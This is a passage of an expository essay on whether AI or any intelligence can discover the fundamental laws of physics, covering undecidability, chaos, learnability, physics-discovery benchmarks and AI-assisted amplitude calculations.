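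Faizal and colleagues also use two other theorems. Alfred Tarski proved that a system of this kind cannot define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on what such a system can prove about the shortest description of a string of digits. Faizal and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can provide a complete theory of everything. They propose a "Meta-Theory of Everything", which adds a truth predicate T(x) from outside the system. T applies to the true statements, including those that no algorithm can derive. They also conclude that the universe cannot be a computer simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm.

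Their link between logic and physics is weak. They say the unprovable truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but they do not derive this. G is a statement about whole numbers. The state of a particular black hole depends on what fell into it, and no one expects a law alone to imply that state, just as Newton's law of gravity alone does not imply where the Earth is today.

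They also misstate Chaitin's theorem, claiming that a system cannot settle any statement too complex to have a short description. The actual theorem is that a system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than a certain length. Complex statements can be easy to prove. If n is a random number with a million digits, the statement "n = n" has no short description, but its proof takes one line.

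Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that proving things about a process is different from carrying it out. His example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, yet anyone with squared paper can carry out each step. A universe that follows rules like these can keep going without anyone settling the undecidable questions about it. The argument against simulation would work only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and Redden notes that there is no evidence of that.

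Other critics reach similar conclusions. *Timeless Projection and Counterspace* objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse computing every truth about the deepest level of reality with approximating what observers can measure. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, credit them with "considerable formal sophistication" but, as the title suggests, think the remedy is mystical. T has an obvious weakness as a remedy, because saying that a predicate applies to all the truths doesn't give anyone a way to find them.

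Faizal and colleagues rely here on an argument made by the philosopher John Lucas and by Penrose. They argued that human understanding must go beyond algorithms, because people can see that G is true although the system cannot prove it. But people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and for a complicated system they usually don't. Luminet objects that people make mistakes, so they are inconsistent and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. If Lucas and Penrose were right, some truths would be closed to every digital computer but open to people, so the 2025 paper would support human superiority over machines rather than a limit on all minds.

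The group now seems less certain on a related point. The 2025 paper cites a companion paper under the title "Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete", but the November 2025 version of the companion paper turns that title into a question, *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025).

### A material that contains a computer

Redden's distinction between knowing the rules and settling every question about them is the main reply to all these arguments. An example from quantum physics is a harder test of this reply than the Game of Life, which is only a game.

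The spectral gap of a quantum system is the energy needed to raise it from its ground state, the state of lowest energy, to the next state. In a gapped material, this energy stays above some fixed amount however large the sample is. In a gapless one, an infinitely large sample has a continuous range of energies directly above the ground state. The difference largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a material is gapped or gapless.

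Cubitt and colleagues imagined particles on a flat square grid. Each particle has d possible states and interacts only with its nearest neighbors, in the same way everywhere. Three tables of numbers describe the system completely: one for neighbors in the same row, one for neighbors in the same column, and one for single particles. They then chose the numbers so that the ground state would encode a computation.

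The input to the computer is a whole number n, which can encode any program. They hid its binary digits in the strength of one interaction. They then used an idea of Feynman's to store a whole computation in a state that does not change. If |ψₜ⟩ is the state of the computer after t steps, the particles' ground state contains

(1/√T) × (|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T−1⟩|ψ_T₋₁⟩),

a quantum combination of all T stages of the computation, each with a label for its time. Nothing actually runs. In the first part of this frozen history, the computer reads the digits of n from the interaction, and in the rest it carries out the program.

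One computer would have too little effect on a large material, so Cubitt and colleagues needed many copies. They used a set of tiles designed by Raphael Robinson, which can cover a plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4. One edge of every square holds a copy of the computer, with as much memory and time as that edge allows.

They also made halting add a little energy. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds this energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total added energy grows without limit. A much simpler state, with no computers in it, then has the lowest energy, and there is a gap above it. If the program never halts, the large squares add no energy, the computers stay in the ground state, and there is no gap. An algorithm that could always determine whether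 the material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

Suppose the program tests the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The material is then gapped exactly if the conjecture is false. Another program could search all proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics and halt if it found a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the corresponding material is gapless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

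The problem is undecidable only for an infinite grid. A finite sample has a finite number of possible states, so a computer could in principle calculate its energy levels to any desired accuracy. The calculation can be hopeless in practice, since even a grid of 10 by 10 particles with two states each needs a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. On an infinite grid, a physicist could study larger and larger samples and find that the gap kept shrinking toward zero, although it would open up again in samples large enough for the program to finish. No general rule can give that size, because such a rule would also solve the halting problem.

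Real crystals are finite, so the theorem does not imply that any of their properties are undecidable. In Wolchover's article, the physicist Claus Kiefer instead attributes the undecidability to the assumption that space is continuous, and he proposes that a final theory should have only separate points of space. But the particles that Cubitt and colleagues consider already sit at separate points. The undecidability arises because there are infinitely many of them, which would also be true in an infinite universe made of separate points.

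The example supports the main reply, because anyone who has the three tables knows the complete law of this world, even though no algorithm can work out all its consequences. Whether that law counts as complete in Chen's sense depends on what it means for the important regularities to follow from it. The tables determine whether there is a gap, but it may be impossible to prove that there is one.

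Undecidable consequences could prevent physicists from recognizing a fundamental law. To test a candidate law, physicists have to work out what it implies at energies they can reach. Faizal and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium, or how a theory's description of the world changes from small scales to large ones. If somebody wrote down the correct theory of quantum gravity but nobody could establish whether it produced ordinary space and time, physicists would have the fundamental law without being able to recognize it. A superintelligence might be in the same position.

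Nobody has shown that any serious candidate is like this. The proofs use materials designed to contain computers, and physicists have determined whether many simpler materials have a gap. Ian Affleck and his colleagues, for instance, proved that a certain chain of magnetic particles has one. An undecidable class of problems can contain many easy ones, and physicists need to solve only the case that describes our universe.

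### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos also means that someone can know a law without knowing what will happen, even in a finite system. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, shows this with a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The rules involve only high-school geometry, since there is no friction and the ball bounces off each disk at the angle at which it arrived.

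Suppose that a ball approaches a disk of radius R along a line that passes the center at a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. If the line is off by a tiny distance db, the angle is off by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the new direction is off by twice that. By the time the ball has traveled the distance L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

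2L × dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, which gives a factor of 5. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk.

Better measurements help only a little. A player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter could predict about three bounces, and a machine that knew it a million times more precisely could predict only about nine more.

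Heninger claims that even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could not get past 12 bounces, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The exact number is doubtful. The uncertainty principle matters much less for heavy objects than for light ones, and physicists at the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors already track movements far smaller than a proton in 40-kilogram mirrors. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle alone would allow a little over 20 bounces. But 20 is still a low limit, and the constant jiggling of the atoms in the ball and the disks would make it hard to do much better than 12 in practice.

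Weather is a more important case. Heninger and Johnson say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that after about ten days, forecasts from simulations are worse than guesses based on the local climate. They do not conclude that intelligence is useless here. Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as that July will be warmer than January, and a superintelligence might be much better at this. In some systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably.

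Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Chaos might also make a brain very hard to simulate, because the simulation might need far more detail than people expect. Chaos alone would not make simulation impossible, since a simulation can behave like a brain without doing exactly what a particular brain would have done, just as a simulated storm can be realistic without matching any real one.

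A capable agent can often avoid or control what it cannot predict. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and avoid the chaotic part of the board, rather than trying to calculate long series of bounces. Control can even make a chaotic system predictable. If a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and aim it to within a tenth of a millimeter, the error would grow to about half a millimeter by the next disk, and the machine would then correct it. It could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without ever needing to predict more than one bounce ahead.

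Such control takes access and energy, and nobody can nudge a star that is about to explode. But physicists who want to discover laws can usually choose what to study, and they look for systems in which small errors stay small. They have plenty of trouble inferring laws from data, but chaos is rarely the main reason. The solar system is chaotic over millions of years, yet astronomers can predict the positions of the planets centuries ahead. Newton could therefore test his law of gravity on the planets rather than on something as hard to predict as the weather.

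## Whether the laws are simple enough to be learned from data

The regular motion of the planets allowed Newton to find his law of gravity. A human or a machine can learn a law from data only if the data contain a pattern that the learner can find in a reasonable time.

### How a law shortens a list of data

Data are compressible if something much shorter than the full list can describe them. Suppose an astronomer records a planet's position 1,000 times and uses 30 bits for each position, 15 for each of two coordinates. Her list takes 30,000 bits. Newton's law lets her replace it with

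a = −GM r/|r|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the Sun, a is its acceleration, M is the mass of the Sun and G is the constant of gravity. The formula and the instructions for using it might take 200 bits. She also needs six numbers: the value of GM, the time between observations, two coordinates for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. At 30 bits each, they take 180 bits. Fewer than 400 bits can therefore do the work of 30,000.

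Real measurements contain random errors, which no law can describe in fewer bits. If the last 5 bits of every position are random error, the astronomer has to keep those 5,000 bits too, and her description grows to about 5,400 bits. A more complicated formula that also fit the errors would take up at least as much space as it saved. Comparing total lengths therefore helps her avoid finding patterns that are not there.

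Hardly any lists are this compressible. There are fewer than 2⁴⁰¹ descriptions of 400 bits or fewer, but 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 30,000 bits. If the positions were random, the chance that any such description fitted them would be less than one in 2²⁹⁵⁹⁹.

For a single planet, Newton's law has no real advantage over Kepler's ellipses, which take about as many numbers to describe. Its advantage is that the same formula also covers moons, comets and falling apples, with only a few more numbers for each new body. Someone compressing a narrow set of data may therefore have no reason to prefer the deeper law.

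### Why nature might be compressible

Einstein wrote in 1936 that "the eternal mystery of the world is its comprehensibility". The physicist Eugene Wigner described a similar puzzle in his 1960 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*. He was especially struck that laws are more accurate than the data that suggested them. By his account, Newton could check the law of gravity only to within about 4 percent, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million, which would not be expected of a mere summary of Newton's data.

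*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, partly explains why neural networks succeed when there are so many possible patterns to learn. If a pattern assigns a yes or a no to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible patterns, or 256 for three inputs. Even a tiny photograph has more than 260 inputs. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes the three as saying that, with that many inputs, a network would need more bits to represent a typical pattern than there are atoms in our universe.

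Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued that physics produces only a very small and unusual selection of these patterns, because its equations are of low order, local and symmetric. For example, these properties greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to describe the energy of a ring of 1,000 tiny magnets that each point up or down. A law for the energy could in general need a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible arrangements. An equation of low order multiplies only a few quantities together. If the energy depends only on single magnets and pairs, 500,500 numbers are enough. If the law is also local, so that magnets affect only their immediate neighbors, 2,000 are enough. If it is also symmetric, meaning it is the same all the way around the ring, it needs only two numbers, one for a single magnet and one for a pair of neighbors.

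The known fundamental equations have these features too. For instance, the formula for the energy in the Standard Model never multiplies more than four fields together. Such formulas also suit neural networks, since four artificial neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

This explains why physics is easy to learn if its laws are local, symmetric and of low order, but not why the laws have those features. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* adds that the existence of a small set of useful patterns does not explain how a network finds them, for example how it learns to recognize dogs from pixels.

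Another reply to Wigner is that people notice only the regularities they can grasp. Physicists had their early successes with pendulums and planets and left turbulence for later. Any regularities in nature that no human could recognize would look like noise, so nobody would count them as failures of physics.

Selection probably accounts for part of the puzzle, but it does not explain the accuracy that impressed Wigner, or why laws also hold in places that nobody picked for their simplicity. For example, light from atoms in distant galaxies shows the same patterns as light from atoms in a laboratory, once astronomers correct for the stretching of the light on its way here.

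It is harder to say whether the fundamental laws are as simple as the known ones. Effective theories can be simple even when the physics beneath them is not. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each colliding billions of times a second, but nearly all the detail averages out, and PV = nRT describes the result well. Physicists could expect to find simple laws at the energies they can reach even if the law at the Planck scale were extremely complicated, so their past success is only modest evidence that the fundamental laws are simple.

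### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) proposed that any pattern in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

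Hassabis draws his evidence from two of DeepMind's successes. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go, so no computer can examine them all, but AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. A typical protein could fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet real proteins fold into the right one within milliseconds. He infers that something about the energies of the shapes must guide the folding. AlphaFold learned enough from about 170,000 known protein structures to predict others, often to within the width of an atom.

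In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) make the more cautious claim that "maybe" most natural systems are learnable. Hassabis's reason is that cells, mountains and planetary orbits have stable structures that have survived over time, and that whatever shaped them probably left a pattern. This is plausible for cells and orbits. But as far as anyone knows, the fundamental laws did not outlast any alternatives, so his argument gives no reason to expect them to be learnable.

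Physicists already knew the laws that govern the atoms in a protein. AlphaFold learned a shortcut to the consequences of those laws, and did not discover a fundamental law either. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Quantum gravity may have a vast number of possible solutions, but physicists have almost no data from the Planck scale, and they cannot write an accurate simulator without the theory they are looking for.

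Taken literally, the conjecture also seems too strong, because computers are part of nature. A phone can use a short program and a secret 256-bit key to produce billions of digits that look random. The program and key together might take a few thousand bits, so the digits are highly compressible. But if the cipher is secure, someone without the key can do little better than try keys one at a time, which would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average. A short law can therefore generate data from which nobody could learn it. Hassabis could reply that he means patterns that arise without engineers. This example would then not count against the conjecture, but the conjecture would no longer follow from general facts about computation.

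### What the proofs of hardness cover

In *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) proved that no efficient method can work out every system's law from measurements, unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient way to solve it would also give an efficient way to solve everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and Hassabis suspects the same.

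In the classical version of the problem, a list p gives the probability of each state of a system, and the law is dp/dt = Lp, where L is a table of the rates at which the system moves from one state to another. After a time t, the law has multiplied the original probabilities by E = e^(Lt), which is also a table. An experimenter who makes enough measurements at that time can work out E, and then has to take a logarithm of E to find L.

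E can have many logarithms. Suppose a strobe light shows a wheel once a second, and the wheel seems to have made a quarter turn each time. It may have made 1¼ turns, or 2¼. A system with 50 independent rhythms is like 50 such wheels. Even with just two candidates for each wheel, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. The experimenter has to find a combination that gives a sensible law, which must, for example, never produce a negative probability.

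Cubitt and his colleagues showed that this search can be as hard as a well-known logic puzzle. The solver is given many groups of three statements and must decide whether the statements can be labelled true or false so that exactly one in every group is true. For any such puzzle, they built a system whose possible laws correspond to the puzzle's solutions. The same holds for quantum systems. They also proved the converse, that the equations can be found efficiently if P = NP.

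The theorem means that every algorithm is slow for some systems, but as with undecidable problems, the case physicists care about may be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard too, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

There are more specific reasons to doubt that the theorem applies to fundamental laws. It covers every equation of the permitted form, including the effective equations of noisy systems, and Cubitt and colleagues point out that a fundamental theory may have to meet further conditions that make it simpler. Locality and symmetry, for example, left the ring of magnets with only two unknown numbers. An exhaustive search also works for small systems, which physicists can often choose to study. Experimenters may avoid the strobe problem if they can take a measurement before any wheel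 has made a full turn.

Cryptographic results are more worrying, because they concern typical cases rather than the worst ones. In 2025 Thomas Schuster, Jonas Haferkamp and Hsin-Yuan Huang showed that no efficient experiment can distinguish the behavior of some fairly simple quantum systems from complete randomness, provided that certain codes are secure against quantum computers. The particles in these systems interact only with their neighbors, and only for a short time. The result implies that no efficient experiment can recognize every phase of matter.

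These systems are artificial, and nobody has found a natural material that behaves like them. But they obey ordinary quantum mechanics, so the known laws do not rule out physics that is local, simple to state and practically impossible to learn from outside. If the Planck scale were like this, more intelligence would help very little, because the proofs apply to every efficient procedure, including any that a superintelligence could use.

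### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Since theory leaves the matter open, researchers have tested whether machines find laws that are known to be simple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

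Vafa and his colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. They trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The network's predictions for one sample of solar systems matched F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance between the planet and its sun. Four other samples gave four other nonsensical formulas. When they trained a model directly on the true masses, speeds and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

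The network seems to have learned just enough for its task. In a related experiment, networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a label that was random at first, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu's group gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added a little noise to the positions during training so that it learned to recover from small errors.

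Their network still did not find Newton's law as long as it could see 100 earlier positions. It found Kepler's ellipses. From its internal activity, Liu's group could read off the length and width of each orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. They then let it see only the last two positions. Newton's law needs no more than that, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

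and the acceleration a depends only on where the planet is now. With just two positions the network could not fit an ellipse, and the force appeared in its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999.

So a transformer can represent Newton's law, and the earlier failure was not due to a limit on what such machines can learn. But Liu's group knew which law they wanted and chose the restriction that would produce it. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network. Physicists looking for an unknown law would have neither advantage.

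The network that found the ellipses was less sensitive to noise than the one that found the force, so it made better long-range predictions. Training a machine to predict well can therefore lead it away from the deeper law, at least when the data cover only one kind of motion. Perhaps the force would be more useful to a network that also had to predict tides, pendulums and cannonballs, as it was to Newton, but neither group tried this.

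### Laws that a model cannot look up

Language models pose a different problem for experimenters, since their training data mentions Newton's law thousands of times. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by altering the formulas of 12 well-known laws from different parts of physics to produce 108 new ones. Each new law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. A model has to choose its own experiments and work out the formula from the results.

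In an easy task, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance. A model could keep two masses fixed and measure the force at distances of 1, 2 and 4. If the results were 64, 8 and 1, it could infer that doubling the distance divides the force by 8, so F ∝ 1/r³. In the hard tasks, the formula has gone through several changes, and the model sees only the behavior of a larger system that other laws also affect. A formula counts as correct if it has the right structure, even if its constants are wrong.

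OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the 11 models that Zheng's group tested, solving 75.9 percent of all tasks and 40.3 percent of the hardest. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, solved only 5.8 percent. The models were very sensitive to noise in the data. A noise level of just 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 percent, and real measurements are usually much noisier. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code made them slightly worse, apparently because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well and refined it instead of looking for another.

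*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. In it, three smaller models use a method for tracking hypotheses. After every experiment, the model records which hypotheses the result supports or contradicts, updates its confidence in each, and lists what remains unexplained. It must review the whole record before submitting an answer.

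| Model | All tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks, with record | Hardest tasks, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 40.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 16.7% | – | – |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 3.7% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 7.4% | 53.0% | 17.6% |

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in the table and would probably score higher, but the smaller models still show what goes wrong. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made claims that its own data did not support in a quarter of its attempts, and in 15.7 percent it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. The record reduced these figures to 19.8 and 9.5 percent. People make both mistakes too, and since better bookkeeping helps, the mistakes do not look like signs of a permanent limit. A third mistake, considering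 too few hypotheses, fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent with the record. This mistake matters most for a law unlike any that physicists have seen.

Yu and colleagues also used DiscoverPhysics, a test in which a model gets noisy data about particles in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics and has to state the law of motion and explain it in words. Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 6.1 percent of these tasks on the first attempt without the record and 15.2 percent with it. With the record and three attempts at each task, it passed 36.4 percent at least once.

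Progress on such tests has been quick. In 2025 the best system on *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems about finding equations in data, got 31.5 percent right. But the tests are easier than real physics because they all use laws simple enough to be found from the data provided. Every law in NewtonBench is a short formula, a few changes away from one in a textbook, and by design the available experiments are enough to find it. A perfect score would show that a machine can find laws of this kind, but it would not be evidence that the fundamental laws of nature are among them.

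Other researchers have tried to make tests of unfamiliar physics less like formula puzzles. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts models in simulated rooms with movable balls. One room obeys normal physics, and each of the other 14 basic rooms differs from it in a single law. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) objects to marking only final answers, because a model can get them right by recalling a similar problem. His test follows a model through four stages, from inferring the rules of an invented physics to reviewing its own predictions.

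### Patterns in real measurements

Simulated data are cleaner than laboratory data, so tests on real measurements are especially valuable. Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo of NYU Abu Dhabi used data on particles that physicists discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. According to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), fairly simple AI techniques found organizing principles behind dozens of particles without any knowledge of the mathematics physicists had used at the time.

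Physicists have used a pattern among known particles to predict a new one. In 1962 they knew of nine related particles that fell into rows of four, three and two, with masses of roughly 1,232, 1,385 and 1,533 MeV respectively. Murray Gell-Mann argued that the pattern needed a tenth particle in a row of its own. The mass rose by about 150 MeV from each row to the next, which put the tenth particle at around 1,680 MeV. Experimenters found it in 1964, at 1,672 MeV.

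The Abu Dhabi result is good evidence that the regularities in the data of the time were strong enough for a machine to find, but weaker evidence that a machine could have replaced the physicists. Particle tables of that era list properties such as strangeness, which physicists had invented because some particles decayed surprisingly slowly. A program that starts from such a table is given part of the answer. Sorting particles into families is also less than discovering the Standard Model, which explains the families in terms of quarks and the forces between them.

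A 2025 experiment at Emory University went further by finding something physicists had not expected. A team including Justin Burton and Ilya Nemenman tracked tiny plastic particles in three dimensions as they floated in an electrically charged gas, a mixture called dusty plasma. The team then trained a neural network to infer the forces on the particles from their motion, which it did with more than 99 percent accuracy. Some of the forces were lopsided, with one particle attracting a second while the second repelled the first. This does not break Newton's rule that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, because the surrounding gas takes up the difference.

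Physicists had expected the lopsided forces, though they had not measured them so precisely. More surprisingly, two common assumptions were wrong. A particle's electric charge does not grow with its size as the standard theory implies, and the distance over which the force fades also depends on the particle's size. As a check, the team used the network to estimate each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the estimates agreed.

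This is a real discovery from data, but of an effective law, since nobody doubts that the dust obeys known electromagnetism. The physicists also built a good deal of knowledge into the network, giving it separate parts for friction, forces between particles and forces from their surroundings. They could repeat the experiment as often as they liked.

### Models that know only old physics

In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis also discusses his test of whether a system with a knowledge cutoff around 1910 could come up with general relativity. He says the answer for now is "clearly no".

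Several groups have now built models with early cutoffs. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one that was first trained on 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from before 1900. Its developers then trained it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as light knocking electrons out of metal in the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on their physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But the developers knew which observations would lead to new physics and chose those for the model. A physicist in 1900 had to guess which of many puzzling results mattered, and most of them turned out to have ordinary explanations.

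Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Old texts come with modern introductions, footnotes and wrong dates, and a single sentence about curved space-time could spoil the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked several historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their answers mostly showed knowledge only of events before their cutoffs, but the check cannot rule out leaks, because a correct answer about an early event could come from a later account of it.

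A failure would be hard to interpret as well, because there is so little old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford made Talkie, the largest model of this kind that they know of. According to abvx, in *Talkie*, it has 13 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, while leading models learn from many trillions. If Talkie failed to predict nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, the reason might be that the model is weak, not that a machine couldn't make the discovery.

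Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models have no mechanism for abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain the facts, and that more text would not give them one. He thinks they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction. His main example is general relativity. He argues that compressing data cannot explain the scientific creativity behind that discovery, because there were so few data to compress.

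Mercury's orbit precesses 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. Writing down that number takes only about 7 bits, far fewer than writing down the equations of general relativity. Someone who wanted only the shortest description of the astronomical data in 1915 should therefore have kept Newton's law and added a correction for Mercury.

But Einstein was also trying to fix problems in existing theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly, which conflicts with special relativity. Experiments had also shown, to about one part in a hundred million, that the mass that resists a push is the same as the mass that gravity pulls on. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence, and general relativity explains it. A machine that tried to compress all of physics, including its theories, would have had more reason to look for something like general relativity than one that had only a list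 of planetary positions.

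## What AI systems have contributed to theoretical physics

To come up with general relativity, a machine would have to propose a new law, but theoretical physicists spend most of their time working out what existing laws imply. AI systems became very good at this in 2026. By November, a physicist had also used one to write a candidate quantum theory of gravity.

### Amplitudes that should have been zero

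The first widely discussed result came in February and concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each possible outcome of a collision has a scattering amplitude, and physicists square its size to get the outcome's probability, as with the photon's two routes. They rarely calculate the amplitude exactly. As Krys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, they calculate the easiest terms first and then add increasingly difficult corrections. The diagrams for the easiest terms branch like trees and contain no closed loops, so physicists call this first approximation the tree level.

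A gluon has positive helicity if its spin points along its direction of motion and negative helicity if its spin points against it. Textbooks argue that the tree amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. In a collision of n gluons, each gluon contributes one polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors either by a momentum or by another polarization vector. A tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so every term must multiply at least two polarization vectors by each other. Physicists can choose conventions that make all such products zero, so the whole amplitude is zero.

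These conventions involve dividing by numbers that depend on the directions of the gluons, and the argument fails if those numbers are zero. Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger studied a "half-collinear" alignment in which they are zero. Gluons in a collider can't line up this way. The alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a hypothetical space-time with two dimensions of time. Physicists study such cases anyway, because the formulas often reveal structure they can use elsewhere.

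According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions. They could not have continued much further by hand, since an ordinary collision of six gluons has 220 tree diagrams and one of ten gluons has more than ten million. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2, set up to work on one problem for hours, found the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists then checked the formula against a standard method for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and against a theorem about particles whose energy approaches zero.

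In 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), Matt von Hippel, who used to work on amplitudes, compares the work behind the paper to a familiar kind of collaboration, in which senior researchers notice something odd, do a few messy calculations, and wait for someone eager to turn them into a general result. He found it annoyingly hard to judge how impressive the model's contribution was, because the paper mentions AI only briefly and the press release has more detail. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had been curious about these amplitudes for about fifteen years, said he had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas.

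OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how the same group gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity. The model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which the physicists had not expected, and drafted the paper. The simplest form of the theorem counts the ways to connect all the points of a network without making a loop. If four points are all linked to one another, there are 16 ways, which the theorem counts with a single calculation on a table of three rows and three columns. For ten points there are 100 million ways, but the table has only nine rows and nine columns. The theorem can similarly reduce a sum over an enormous number of tree diagrams to a much smaller calculation.

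The model produced its first ideas quickly, so most of the time between the two papers went into checking derivations and writing them up. OpenAI calls the result a small step toward reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. The step is very small because tree amplitudes of gravitons already belong to the effective quantum theory of gravity that physicists trust at ordinary energies, and the difficulties arise in the corrections to those amplitudes.

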